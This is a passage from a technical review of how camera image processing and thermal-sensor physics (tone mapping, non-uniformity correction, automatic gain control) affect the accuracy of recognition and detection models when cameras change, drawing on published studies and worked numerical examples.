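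Tone mapping fits a wide range of brightness into a narrower one. Local methods divide the picture into tiles and spread the values in each tile over the available range. This makes the distribution of pixel values much flatter, but it also makes each pixel's value depend on its surroundings. The same grey vehicle can look lighter in a dark street than beside a white wall. Automatic gain control can cause similar changes in thermal images.

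Gamma correction raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power of about 0.45. A value of 0.01 becomes 0.13 and 0.5 becomes 0.73, which spreads out dark tones and compresses bright ones. Sharpening subtracts a blurred copy of the picture from the original, which leaves mostly edges and noise. It then amplifies this difference and adds it back to the original. Too much sharpening creates bright and dark borders along edges.

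*Dark-ISP* (2025) divides the ISP into a linear part that calibrates the sensor and a non-linear part that maps tones, which is a useful division for comparing cameras. Black level, white balance and colour correction compensate for a particular detector and light source, and an engineer can check them against a grey card or colour chart. Tone mapping and sharpening are largely choices about appearance and have no single correct setting.

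The order of the stages also varies. *ISP4ML* (Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues, 2019) puts denoising first and tone mapping before demosaicing, whereas Oala and colleagues sharpened the full-colour image and then denoised it. Two ISPs with the same stages can therefore produce different pictures from the same raw data.

### Changing the sensor with and without an ISP

Hansen and colleagues tested whether a recognition model needs an image signal processor (ISP). They had no large labelled collection of raw photographs, so they simulated one. They ran ImageNet's finished pictures through an approximate inverse of each ISP stage and added noise, using parameters measured on a real sensor. They then trained some networks on these simulated raw images and others on the same images after a software ISP had processed them.

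The image signal processor raised the accuracy of MobileNets, a family of small networks for devices such as phones, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Larger networks gained less, with 3.6 points for ResNet-50 and 2.3 for the even larger ResNet-101. Black-level subtraction and tone mapping together accounted for 5.8 of the 7.0 points. Hansen and colleagues credit tone mapping with this gain, since black-level subtraction only subtracts a constant, which hardly changes the shape of the distribution of pixel values. Denoising raised accuracy by 0.27 points on raw images and 0.09 on processed ones, both within the normal variation between training runs, and it made several networks slightly worse.

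To find out why tone mapping helped so much, the researchers raised every pixel value in a set of small photographs to a power between 1 and 10, which pushes the values toward zero, as in raw data. Apart from tiny rounding errors, this change is reversible and removes no information. A network trained and tested on the most strongly altered photographs still lost 3.7 points. Part of an ISP's benefit therefore comes from presenting the same information in a form that suits standard training methods. Better training methods for raw data might reduce this benefit.

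Hansen and colleagues ran the most direct test of a change of camera, using simulated images for two automotive and surveillance-type sensors, the onsemi AR0231 and the Sony IMX290. They trained the largest MobileNet on images for the first sensor and tested it on images for the second. With an ISP tuned to each sensor, accuracy fell by 4.3 points. Without an ISP, it fell by 21.8 points according to the paper's text, or 22.2 according to its table (from 53.9% to 31.7%). By either figure, the network lost about two-fifths of its accuracy on raw data, and the ISPs made the drop about four-fifths smaller.

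The test is biased towards the ISP in several ways. The software ISP reversed largely the same steps that produced the simulated raw data, and one team tuned the processing for both sensors. The simulation used a matrix to represent the colour difference between the sensors, which another matrix can undo, but real colour filters can differ in ways that no matrix corrects. The test also compared a full ISP only with no ISP, so it is unclear how much of the loss simple black-level subtraction and channel scaling would have prevented.

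Hansen and colleagues tested whether processing helps on 4,000 real raw photographs of 50 objects from the IMX290. They report an average gain of 5.0 points from the ISP. The accuracies in their appendix give an average gain of 2.8 points when only the top answer counts and 6.4 when any of the top five may be right. The best network named only 15% of the objects correctly with its top answer. These photographs support the general finding that processing helps, but they do not confirm the result of the sensor swap because they all came from one sensor.

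### Why similar accuracy can hide different decisions

Cidon and colleagues define instability as the share of images that a model gets right on one device and clearly wrong on another. Instability was 14 to 17% across their five phones. They did not count images that the model got wrong on every phone, because it is hard to say which of two wrong labels is worse.

For two devices, let $a$ be the share of images that the model gets right only with device A, and $b$ the share it gets right only with device B. The difference in accuracy is $a-b$, but the instability is $a+b$. If the model is 60% accurate with both devices, the instability could be anything from 0 to 80%.

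Cidon and colleagues knew of no phone that gives access to its full ISP pipeline, so they used two desktop programs as substitutes. They converted the same raw iPhone and Samsung photographs with ImageMagick and with Adobe Photoshop. The classifier's accuracy was 54.75% on the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% on the Photoshop versions. Its instability, the share of images it got right in one version and wrong in the other, was 14.11%. About 9.5% of the images were classified correctly only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop. These changes partly cancel out in the average, so the five-point difference in accuracy understates how many images were affected by the choice of program.

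Compression also caused instability. When Cidon and colleagues saved photographs as JPEG files at three quality levels, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the images were unstable. Across four file formats, 9.66% were unstable. The phones' processors and operating systems had very little effect. When five phones classified identical JPEG files, 0.64% of the images were unstable. With PNG files, none were, which suggests that the phones had decoded the JPEG files differently.

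It is doubtful that the ISP causes nearly all the disagreement between phones, even though two converters produced about as much of it as five phones did. When Cidon and colleagues converted raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung phone with the same program, instability was only 11.5% lower on average than with the phones' own JPEG files. The phones may have done some processing before saving their raw files, and their lenses and detectors still differed.

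Another reason is that the causes of instability overlap. The classifier had low confidence on most of the unstable images, so almost any small change could alter its answer. If two cameras differ in both noise and sharpening, either difference may be enough to change the answer for the same borderline image. Removing only one of them then changes little, and the effects measured separately can add up to more than the total. However, on some images the classifier was very confident with one phone and not with the other, so the disagreement was not confined to borderline cases.

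### How detectors respond to different ISP settings

The phone tests show that processing matters, but not which settings matter most. In *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception*, Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues (2019) called the ISP's configuration the key factor in controlling image quality for computer vision. Most experiments on the question then used simulated raw data or pictures adjusted after processing.

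For *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (2023), Molloy, Deegan and colleagues photographed cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a car park in daylight, using two Canon cameras and one Lumix camera, and selected 580 raw images containing 8,156 objects. An ISP can have tens to hundreds of adjustable parameters, and experts usually set them by eye, so Molloy and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that any two ISPs have the same configuration. An expert tuned a default ISP for each camera model. Molloy and colleagues then varied one ISP stage at a time and ran 14 existing detectors on the results without retraining them.

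Accuracy declined gradually as the settings moved away from the default. Across all the detectors, changes in contrast caused the largest losses, followed by edge enhancement, denoising, gamma, hue, saturation, tone mapping and demosaicing. This ranking depends on how far each setting moved. For instance, saturation ranged from greyscale to four times normal, and hue shifted by up to 300 degrees. Both changes are far larger than the differences between two competently tuned cameras.

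Detection of small objects degraded sooner and more severely than detection of large ones. With the default ISP, a version of Faster R-CNN detected small objects better than YOLOv5m, with an average precision of 16.7 against 13.7. Changes in denoising, saturation or contrast removed this lead. A buyer who chooses a detector using images from one ISP may therefore choose the wrong detector for another ISP.

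Stronger denoising mainly caused the detectors to miss objects. The average precision lost through missed objects rose from 17.8 to 21 points for YOLOv5m and from 24.7 to 39.7 points for Faster R-CNN. The average confidence of the remaining detections rose as the images became more blurred, probably because the detectors no longer detected the harder objects. A system that monitored average confidence would therefore have shown an improvement while the detectors missed more objects.

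These losses reflect both unfamiliar appearance and lost information, because the detectors had not been trained on the new settings. In *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by retraining. They processed raw night-time driving images with 21 ISP configurations and also used raw Bayer data with and without gamma correction. They fine-tuned four detectors on each of the 23 input types, producing 92 models.

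After retraining, gamma and overall gain had a negligible effect, according to the abstract. This makes sense because a network can learn to compensate for a smooth brightness curve as long as little information is lost. Saturation had the largest effect. Across the range of saturation settings, YOLOv8m lost 26.2 points of mean average precision, while Faster R-CNN lost only 2.2. The images must still have contained most of the information Faster R-CNN needed, so YOLOv8m's loss probably has more to do with how that network learns than with missing information.

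Vijayakumar and colleagues also divided their results into five distance ranges between 0 and 75 metres. Detection worsened with distance, and no ISP setting reversed the decline. A distant object covers few pixels, and processing cannot supply detail that the detector never recorded. The abstract does not give the accuracy at each distance, so it does not show whether the choice of ISP matters more for distant objects than near ones.

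Both studies include some extreme settings, whereas Oala and colleagues compared ordinary alternatives. They combined three demosaicing, two sharpening and two denoising methods into twelve ISPs. For each ISP, they trained one model to classify white blood cells in microscope images and another to mark cars in drone images. They tested each model on the same raw images processed by the other ISPs.

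The average accuracy for blood cells fell from 0.82 to 0.80. For cars, the average overlap between the marked area and the true area, as a fraction of their combined area, fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Some combinations did much worse than these averages, including one ISP that caused a severe drop for the blood-cell models. In one comparison, changing only the demosaicing method reduced the overlap for cars from 0.70 to 0.67 or 0.66, depending on the replacement. Molloy and colleagues ranked demosaicing last, but it can still lower scores by a few points when objects are small.

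Oala and colleagues also used optimisation to search for ISP parameters that harmed each model while changing the images as little as possible. For the blood-cell classifier, the most harmful individual changes were to black level and denoising. At one setting of the search, changing the blur altered the pixels almost twice as much as changing the black level, but the resulting loss of accuracy was about a third smaller. Checking that two cameras' images look alike, or have similar pixel values, is therefore not a safe substitute for running the model.

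### Feeding the model raw data

If different ISPs cause different decisions, one possible remedy is to leave the ISP out. Researchers have mostly studied this as a way to save computing time and energy in cars, and the results up to 2023 conflict. *Enhanced Object Detection by Integrating Camera Parameters into Raw Image-Based Faster R-CNN* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which raw input scored more than 38% below processed images in mean average precision. It also cites an experiment on simulated raw data in which copying neighbouring values into the missing colour channels nearly closed the gap. *Exploring the Viability of Bypassing the Image Signal Processor* (2023) reports that bypassing the ISP had a negligible effect on convolutional detectors.

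The results may conflict partly because the studies used different kinds of raw data. *Toward RAW Object Detection* (Xu, 2023) found that detectors built for 8-bit images did much worse on raw data with a high dynamic range, and that their performance fell further as the range increased. Its dataset covers driving by day and night with a 24-bit range. PASCALRAW, which many other experiments use, contains 12-bit daylight photographs from a single Nikon camera, and its objects are large and easy to detect.

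Wei and colleagues gave a raw-input Faster R-CNN the camera's ISO, exposure time, focal length and f-number along with each image from PASCALRAW, and mean average precision improved by 4.2%. A model that receives these settings could in principle adjust for their effects, but PASCALRAW's images all come from one camera, so the result doesn't show whether this helps when the camera changes.

More recent work suggests that a model doesn't need a conventional ISP if it can train on raw data from the camera it will use. In *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), detectors given plain demosaiced data from PASCALRAW scored within 0.6 points of those given the default ISP's output. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that single-stage detectors, which locate and classify objects in one pass, performed about as well at night on raw Bayer data as on the default ISP's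 output. In *POS-ISP* (2026), several ISPs with settings optimised for a particular task generally outperformed the camera's own ISP.

A model that works well on one camera may not work well on another. Cameras differ in exposure, colour sensitivity and bit depth, and according to *RAWild* (2026), these differences make raw images vary much more between sensors than finished images do. *RAWild* tries to overcome this with a tone-mapping method for several sensors and simulated raw data covering many kinds of sensor. This approach restores part of what an image signal processor (ISP) normally does, which is to bring different raw data into a common form.

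*UniISP* (2026) directly tests whether a learned ISP transfers between cameras. After training on Sony images, the system scored 32.1 in mean average precision on Nikon images without further training. A detector trained on the Nikon's raw data, with no ISP, scored 34.2, and a version of the learned ISP trained on Nikon images did best. The learned processing transferred reasonably well, but training on Nikon images would be better if enough labelled ones were available.

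Performance can differ noticeably even between closely related cameras. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) reports that a baseline model trained on raw data from an iPhone XS Max fell from 57.55 to 54.21 when tested with the colour response of an iPhone X. The paper calls this drop small and attributes its size to the similarity of the two phones. However, losing three points could cause a system that only just meets its accuracy requirement to miss it.

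### When an ISP reduces the difference and when it adds to it

Hansen and colleagues argue that finished images are a standard representation that depends relatively little on the sensor. Molloy and colleagues describe ISPs as subjectively tuned systems that rarely match. Both descriptions can be true, because how closely the images match depends on whether the two ISPs are tuned to produce the same kind of picture. In the simulated sensor swap, one team tuned both ISPs toward a common result. Two manufacturers have no reason to do this, so the 4.3-point loss is better treated as an estimate of what careful tuning might achieve than as a prediction for two cameras bought on the open market.

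Many users also lack the access needed for careful tuning. With hardware ISPs, users can commonly change certain numerical settings but learn little about the algorithms behind them. Some phone ISPs process a photograph differently depending on the object and its surroundings, so even someone with a complete list of settings could not predict the output.

Processing can also remove detail. *Beyond RGB* (2025) points out that demosaicing can blur fine patterns, noise reduction can suppress texture, and tone mapping can weaken detail in highlights and shadows. *FreqAdapt* (2026) objects that errors can accumulate in conventional ISPs because each stage works on the output of the one before. Two cameras may therefore match in average brightness and colour even though one has discarded detail needed for recognition.

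An ISP mismatch may also be small in daylight but larger at night. In *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), a network that predicts image quality was trained on the output of one denoiser. Its predictions remained useful with another denoiser but became less accurate, especially at high ISO. The network does not recognise objects, but the same effect probably occurs in recognition, because a denoiser changes a noisy image more than a clean one.

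To find out how much processing matters for two particular cameras, an engineer would ideally test every combination of sensor and ISP. Suppose a model is right on 80% of scenes with the old sensor and old ISP, 76% with only the ISP changed, 74% with only the sensor changed, and 78% with both changed. The new ISP lowers accuracy by four points on the old sensor but raises it by four on the new one, which it was tuned for. Because the ISP's effect depends on the sensor, no single percentage describes its share of the difference.

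Such a test is possible only if each ISP can read the other sensor's raw data, which often requires a software copy of the ISP. Simulation can help if it applies each change at the right stage. *RawVLA* (2026), a study of robots that act on camera images, describes a procedure that applies changes in exposure and noise to the raw data before the ISP processes it, as in a real camera. An ISP cannot restore information that a bad exposure failed to capture, and this missing information was the main difficulty with many of the photographs in ImageNet-ES.

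The processing can also change after testing. A manufacturer may alter tone mapping or sharpening in a routine software update, and one such update to mammography machines affected a deployed cancer-detection model. If every stored image includes the ISP's software version and settings, the operator can at least tell when the processing no longer matches what the model was tested on.

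## What is different about thermal cameras?

A thermal camera has no colour mosaic and needs no white balance, so it lacks several of the steps that make images from two visible-light cameras differ. However, its lens, housing and detector are warm and emit the same kind of radiation that the camera records, so the picture can change even when the scene, software and settings stay the same.

### Two detector types and two wavebands

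Most inexpensive thermal cameras use an uncooled microbolometer, an array of tiny resistors with one for each pixel. Infrared radiation warms each resistor slightly, which changes its resistance, and the electronics turn this change into a number. Some other thermal cameras use a photon detector, which works more like the detector in an ordinary camera. Photons free electrons in a semiconductor, and the electronics measure the charge. Infrared photons carry little energy, so the semiconductor has to release electrons easily. At room temperature, its own heat would release far more of them than the scene does. Such a detector usually needs a cooler, often one that reaches about −196 °C, which adds cost, bulk and a part that wears out.

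The two types also respond differently to motion. A photon detector starts each exposure afresh, whereas a microbolometer element is always exposed to the scene and takes time to warm up and cool down. Saragadam, Dave and colleagues (2021), in *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks*, give the temperature change of an element when the incoming radiation jumps from $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_2$:

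$$\Delta T(t) = \frac{\alpha}{G}\left[\Phi_1 e^{-t/\tau} + \Phi_2\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{C}{G}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the element's conversion efficiency, $C$ its heat capacity and $G$ the rate at which it loses heat to its surroundings. The element completes 63% of the change after one time constant $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds, a hot object that crosses a pixel in 10 milliseconds reaches only 63% of its full contrast and leaves a fading trail. A cooled camera with a 1-millisecond exposure would show the same object almost sharp. A model trained on the cooled camera's images would probably miss some fast targets in the other camera's images, even if both cameras had the same NETD.

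Thermal cameras work mainly in two bands, mid-wave infrared from 3 to 5 micrometres and long-wave infrared from 8 to 14. By Planck's law, a surface at 27 °C emits about 14 times as much radiation at 10 micrometres as at 4. But warming the surface by 1 °C raises its emission by about 4% at 4 micrometres and only 1.6% at 10. So a mid-wave camera receives less radiation than a long-wave camera, but with more relative contrast. In daylight it also receives more reflected sunlight, which can make a shiny panel look hotter than it is.

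*A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that converting an image from one infrared band to another is extremely difficult, because materials emit, reflect and transmit differently at different wavelengths. Two kinds of paint at the same temperature may therefore look alike in one band and different in another. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air also absorb some wavelengths much more than others. Smaller differences can arise within a band. If one long-wave detector responds most strongly at 9 micrometres and another at 11, they weight the same radiation differently.

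Thermal cameras that differ in wavelength band usually differ in detector type too. Uncooled microbolometers mostly work in the long-wave band, and mid-wave cameras are mostly cooled, so comparing a microbolometer camera with a mid-wave camera seldom shows whether the band or the detector type affected the results.

### Why every element has its own gain and offset

Saragadam and colleagues derive the response of a microbolometer element from its heat balance. The element gains heat from the radiation $\Phi$ that falls on it and loses heat by its own emission $\Phi_d$. Once its temperature has settled, its resistance has changed by

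$$\Delta R = \frac{\alpha\beta R\,(\Phi - \Phi_d)}{G}$$

where $R$ is its average resistance and $\beta$ describes how strongly resistance depends on temperature. A current $I$ through the element turns this change into a voltage:

$$\Delta V = g\,\Phi + o, \qquad g = \frac{I\alpha\beta R}{G}, \qquad o = -g\,\Phi_d$$

These are each pixel's gain and offset in the general camera formula. Small manufacturing differences in $R$, $\beta$ or $G$ give each element its own gain. If one element loses heat 2% more slowly than its neighbour, its gain is about 2% higher. The offset includes the element's own emission, so it changes whenever the detector's temperature changes.

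The rest of the camera adds to the offset. The housing and lens barrel radiate onto the detector, and the lens surfaces can reflect an unfocused image of the detector back onto itself (the narcissus effect). These contributions usually vary smoothly across the picture. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) lists uneven transmission through the lens as another reason pixels give different values for the same radiation. The readout electronics work line by line, so small differences between readout circuits produce stripes.

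The temperature around a thermal camera can strongly affect its images. In *Estimating temperatures with low-cost infrared cameras using deep neural networks*, Oz, Sochen and colleagues (2023) pointed a FLIR Tau2, a low-cost microbolometer camera, at a calibrated heat source held at 40 °C and changed the temperature around the camera. The grey levels rose or fell nonlinearly with the surrounding temperature, although the camera had run its internal correction before each measurement. Images taken at surrounding temperatures of 18.1 °C and 53.7 °C also had different spatial patterns, so subtracting one constant from every pixel would not make them match.

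The pattern changes slowly from frame to frame. Saragadam and colleagues recorded a uniform surface with two FLIR cameras, the low-resolution Lepton and the medium-resolution Boson. The correlation between the patterns in different frames stayed above 0.8 for up to 20 frames and fell to about 0.6 over 500. The pattern's texture also differed between the cameras, with nearby pixels correlated over a distance of about 3 pixels in the Lepton and 5 in the Boson.

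Cooled photon detectors also have unequal gains and offsets that need correction. Their coolers keep them at a steady temperature, which removes one major cause of drift, but the lens can still warm up.

### Correcting two pixels at two temperatures

The standard remedy for unequal pixels is two-point non-uniformity correction (NUC). A technician shows the camera a uniform surface at two known temperatures and records what every pixel reads. Suppose pixel $i$ reads $r_{i,1}$ at the lower temperature and $r_{i,2}$ at the higher one, and the averages over all pixels are $m_1$ and $m_2$. The corrected reading is $r_i' = a_i r_i + b_i$, and it should equal the average at both temperatures:

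$$a_i r_{i,1} + b_i = m_1, \qquad a_i r_{i,2} + b_i = m_2$$

Subtracting the left equation from the right one eliminates $b_i$, which gives

$$a_i = \frac{m_2 - m_1}{r_{i,2} - r_{i,1}}, \qquad b_i = m_1 - a_i r_{i,1}$$

For a detector with only two pixels, the numbers might be these:

| | Reading at 20 °C | Reading at 40 °C | Gain $a$ | Offset $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 8,000 | 9,000 | 1.1 | −650 |
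| Pixel B | 8,300 | 9,500 | 0.917 | 541.7 |
| Average of A and B | 8,150 | 9,250 | | |

After correction, both pixels read 8,150 at 20 °C and 9,250 at 40 °C, so one degree corresponds to 1,100 / 20 = 55 counts. Between and beyond these two calibration temperatures, the correction is accurate only to the extent that each pixel's response is linear.

If the camera warms up and B's raw offset drifts by 60 counts, the stored gain reduces this to 0.917 × 60 = 55 counts, so B reads 1 °C too high. If the camera's NETD is 0.05 °C, the error is 20 times as large. A vehicle 1 °C warmer than its background would be no brighter than this false spot. The error stays in place from frame to frame, so averaging frames from a fixed camera does not remove it. When Saragadam and colleagues averaged 100 images from a motionless camera, the pattern remained.

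NETD normally measures only the noise that changes between frames, so a camera could meet an NETD specification of 0.05 °C and still show a fixed pattern many times stronger. NETD is therefore a poor predictor of how well a recognition model will work on a new thermal camera, unless the buyer also knows how strong the fixed pattern becomes between corrections.

Drift can create a pattern even when it is the same at every pixel. If the raw offsets of A and B both rise by 60 counts, their corrected values rise by 66 and 55 counts because their stored gains differ. The 11-count difference corresponds to 0.2 °C, or four times the NETD.

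A simpler one-point correction changes only the offsets. Adding 150 to A and subtracting 150 from B would make both read 8,150 at 20 °C. But at 40 °C, A would read 9,150 and B 9,350, a difference of about 3.6 °C. Many cameras combine the two methods, using gains measured once at the factory and updating the offsets during use.

These corrections are specific to each detector. Oz and colleagues warn that applying one camera's calibration data to another leaves noticeable fixed-pattern noise. A maintenance team that replaces a failed thermal detector with an identical model must therefore also replace the correction table. This matters less for visible-light cameras, whose fixed-pattern noise is usually too faint to see.

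### How cameras renew the correction, and what goes wrong

Many microbolometer cameras use a shutter to update their offset correction. The shutter closes in front of the detector and presents a nearly uniform surface, so any remaining pattern must come from the camera, which stores the pattern and subtracts it from later frames. In the FLIR camera described in *Uncooled Microbolometer Arrays for Ground Based Astronomy* (2019), the shutter closes about every 2.5 minutes, or sooner if the temperature changes considerably. Readings climb steadily between closures and return to their starting level after each one. Two frames taken seconds apart, one before and one after a closure, can therefore differ more than two frames taken a minute apart with no closure between them.

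While the shutter is closed, the camera cannot record the scene, and many cameras repeat the last frame. If the shutter stays closed for half a second, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second appears to stop and then jump 5 metres. The recognition model detects the vehicle in the frozen frame, but at an old position, and a tracker that links detections over time may lose it. Saragadam and colleagues add that the moving shutter causes vibration and increases power use.

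A single shutter measurement also leaves part of the error in place because it does not update the gains. If B's raw response rises by 1%, from 60 to 60.6 counts per degree, and the shutter resets its offset at 20 °C, then B is wrong by 11 corrected counts when it views a 40 °C object, which is again 0.2 °C. A shutter behind the lens also blocks the lens's own radiation, so its reference image does not contain the pattern that a warm lens adds. This may partly explain why the Tau2 still depended on its surroundings after each correction.

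Scene-based correction uses ordinary images instead of the shutter. When the camera moves, the scene shifts across the detector while the pattern stays where it is. Software can separate the two by aligning the frames or by assuming that, over time, the scene averages out to roughly the same value at every pixel. *Derivative Based Focal Plane Array Nonuniformity Correction* (2017) estimates the pattern from image shifts of one pixel. Saragadam and colleagues' method can work with as few as three images, but it needs both horizontal and vertical movement because the patterns run mainly along rows and columns.

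If an object doesn't move relative to the camera, the software can treat it as part of the pattern and subtract it. Suppose a parked vehicle is 2 °C, or 110 counts, warmer than the road, and the software removes 1% of each pixel's remaining difference from the background in every frame. After 100 frames, or just over three seconds at 30 frames per second, it has removed 63% of the vehicle's contrast, leaving about 40 counts. When the vehicle drives away, the software is still subtracting the other 70, so a dark vehicle-shaped patch, called a ghost, remains on the road. An object detector could miss the parked vehicle and then report the patch. Some software prevents ghosts by not updating its correction while the image is still, but this lets drift accumulate.

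Other methods work on single images. One removes stripes by matching each column's brightness distribution to those of its neighbours, but this can also weaken real vertical structures such as masts, and it leaves errors that vary along a column. Saragadam and colleagues object to methods that assume every pixel in a column has the same error, because real images don't fit that assumption.

### How a hot object changes the contrast of a target

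Thermal detectors commonly deliver 14-bit values, which allow 16,384 levels, while displays and most pretrained recognition models expect 8-bit images. Automatic gain control (AGC) makes the conversion. The simplest version stretches each frame between its lowest and highest value:

$$x = 255\,\frac{y - y_{\min}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

The vehicle in the earlier example is 2 °C warmer than the road, at 55 counts per degree. If the scene ranges from 10 to 30 °C, its readings span 1,100 counts and the vehicle is about 25 grey levels brighter than the road. If a small fire at the edge of the picture then raises the highest temperature to 110 °C, the readings span 5,500 counts and the vehicle is only 5 grey levels brighter, although neither its temperature nor the road's has changed.

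The image also loses information, because each grey level now covers 0.39 °C, up from 0.08 °C before the fire. That is about eight times the NETD. Wheels or an engine cover 0.2 °C warmer than the rest of the vehicle may now have the same grey level as the rest, leaving the difference visible only in the 14-bit frame.

Each common alternative has a weakness. One method ignores the lowest and highest 1% of pixel values, so a small fire no longer affects the rest of the picture. But 1% of a 640 × 512 image is about 3,300 pixels, so a hot vehicle 57 pixels wide and 57 high could turn into a plain white shape. Histogram equalisation assigns more grey levels to temperatures that occupy more of the picture. This brings out the texture of a large field but may leave few levels for a small target. Methods that adjust each region separately limit the influence of hot objects elsewhere in the picture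 but, like local tone mapping, make a target's brightness depend on its surroundings.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Chameleon*, measured how the choice of conversion affects object detection. They converted the same 14-bit road images in several ways and trained three detectors on the results. The images came from FLIR-ADAS v2, which has 10,724 training images from the United States, England and France, and 2,151 test images. They also tested the detectors, without further training, on 955 images from STheReO, a Korean collection. The table gives mean average precision. "Learned" is their own method, a small network that chooses the conversion to suit the task.

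| Conversion to the model's input | RetinaNet, FLIR | YOLOX, FLIR | Sparse R-CNN, FLIR | RetinaNet, STheReO | YOLOX, STheReO | Sparse R-CNN, STheReO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR's own gain control | 25.2 | 53.5 | 37.5 | – | – | – |
| Lowest to highest value | 22.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 20.8 | 46.5 | 34.9 |
| Without the extreme 1% | 24.1 | 49.1 | 38.4 | 31.2 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| Histogram equalisation | 23.4 | 40.7 | 39.1 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 10.7 |
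| Full 14-bit range | 20.1 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 27.7 | 40.9 | 4.1 |
| Learned | 34.7 | 56.0 | 45.7 | 36.1 | 48.3 | 39.5 |

On the FLIR images, YOLOX lost 12.8 points when histogram equalisation replaced FLIR's own gain control. Sparse R-CNN gained slightly from the same change, but its histogram-equalised version scored only 10.7 on the Korean images, compared with 34.9 for the version with the simplest stretch. Good results on one collection therefore don't reliably predict which conversion will work well on another. The Korean images differ in place and temperature and perhaps in camera, so the drop has no single cause.

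Changing cameras could reduce accuracy more than the experiment shows. Each detector was apparently trained and tested on images converted in the same way, so the differences reflect how well each conversion suits the detector. If a deployed model starts receiving images from a different gain control, those images will also look different from the ones it was trained on, which would probably reduce accuracy further.

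*A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) notes that systems for automatic detection and tracking use the camera's raw output because most image enhancement discards information irreversibly. But in tests by Lee and colleagues, scaling the full raw 14-bit range gave the worst results for all three detectors on the FLIR images. The scene occupied only a narrow part of that range, so objects had very little contrast. Hansen and colleagues found something similar with visible-light images.

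Temperature is a more promising input. Lee and colleagues convert raw counts to degrees with a formula based on Planck's law and each camera's calibration constants, which should give the same object similar values on different cameras. This requires accurate constants, and Oz and colleagues report that low-cost cameras are typically wrong by up to 3 °C. Another option is to record how much warmer or cooler each pixel is than its surroundings. *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026) does this to inspect buildings, subtracting a local background estimate and keeping the sign of the difference. This largely removes a slow drift across the whole image, but not stripes.

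Standard training distortions may not solve the problem either. When Lee and colleagues trained Sparse R-CNN on images converted with the simplest stretch, adding random brightness changes lowered its score on the FLIR test images from 37.9 to 36.9, and random gamma changes lowered it to 35.0. The test images used the same conversion as the training images, so these distortions might still help with images from another camera.

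### Does fixed-pattern noise harm recognition?

Engineers often assume that fixed-pattern noise harms machine vision. *Smoothness-based Edge Detection using Low-SNR Camera for Robot Navigation* (2017) calls images with this noise unusable for robots that map their surroundings as they move, and the 2017 paper on derivative-based correction asserts that the noise affects machine vision as well as human observers. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a measurement of detection accuracy.

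Research on correction methods mostly measures image quality. Saragadam and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio 10 decibels higher than that of competing methods, which means one tenth of the mean squared error. Oz and colleagues report an average temperature error of 0.37 °C. *Development and Performance of an Instrumentation Laboratory for Infrared Medical Imaging* (2026) reports a spread between pixels of at most 0.045 °C on black-painted paper, apparently after row and column correction. *DestripeCycleGAN* (2024) removes stripes from infrared images and leaves tests on tasks that use the cleaned images to future work. These figures do not predict recognition accuracy. A cleaner image may not help if the recognition model already ignored the stripes, and a correction that lowers the average error may still erase a small target.

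Robustness tests for infrared detectors often use other kinds of degradation. *WiSE-OD* applies random noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, snow, frost and fog. *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (2023) uses random noise, blur, brightness, contrast, coarse pixels and compression, but leaves out weather on the grounds that it hardly affects infrared images. The comparison of triangle classifiers with YOLO detectors covered only blur, sampling and random noise.

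Random noise is a poor substitute for stripes. A network filter that responds to vertical edges ten pixels high combines ten rows, which reduces independent pixel noise by a factor of about 3.2. A column stripe has the same value in all ten rows, so it keeps its full strength and can look like a real edge. Stripes also stay in place from frame to frame, so a system that requires several detections in succession would filter out more false alarms caused by random noise than by stripes. However, a network trained on striped images could learn to ignore the stripes because they are so regular. Only a test with the actual detector can show which effect is larger.

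*Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) tests detection on two collections of paired visible and thermal images, FLIR-Aligned and KAIST. The test simulates documented faults of microbolometers and other infrared arrays, and increases most of them gradually from a clean image to a chosen maximum. It adds the faults to either the thermal or the visible image in a pair and leaves the other clean. Every method receives identical faults.

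The main strengths of this design are that it measures recognition and keeps the scene fixed. But the simulated faults are "not calibrated replicas of a specific sensor", so a severity of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a specific number of minutes since the last correction. The detectors also receive a clean visible image when the thermal one fails. They can partly rely on it by day, so their performance may drop less than that of a system with only a thermal camera.

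These designs cannot measure how many detections an operator would lose to the 1 °C error in the worked example. That error is large compared with the contrast of a faint target but small compared with that of a vehicle with its engine running. The harm from a stale correction therefore probably depends heavily on the target's contrast and how many pixels it covers, as the harm from noise did in visible-light images.

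### The same targets in mid-wave and long-wave images

A small laboratory collection allows a rare comparison of two infrared detectors on the same military targets. Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation*, describe it as 461 pairs of mid-wave and long-wave images, from which they cut 572 pictures of single targets at distances of 1 to 4 kilometres. The seven target classes include a tank, a pickup and unknown vehicles. The mid-wave detector is made of indium antimonide, and the long-wave one is a quantum-well photodetector. Both are photon detectors, so neither has the slow response of microbolometers.

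With labels for all the training images, one classifier correctly identified 95.95% of the mid-wave test images, and another correctly identified 93.68% of the long-wave ones. Sami and colleagues then treated the long-wave images as unlabeled. They trained networks to translate mid-wave images into synthetic long-wave ones and back, and used the mid-wave labels to guide a new long-wave classifier. It reached 80.00% accuracy, compared with 78.95% for their earlier translation method.

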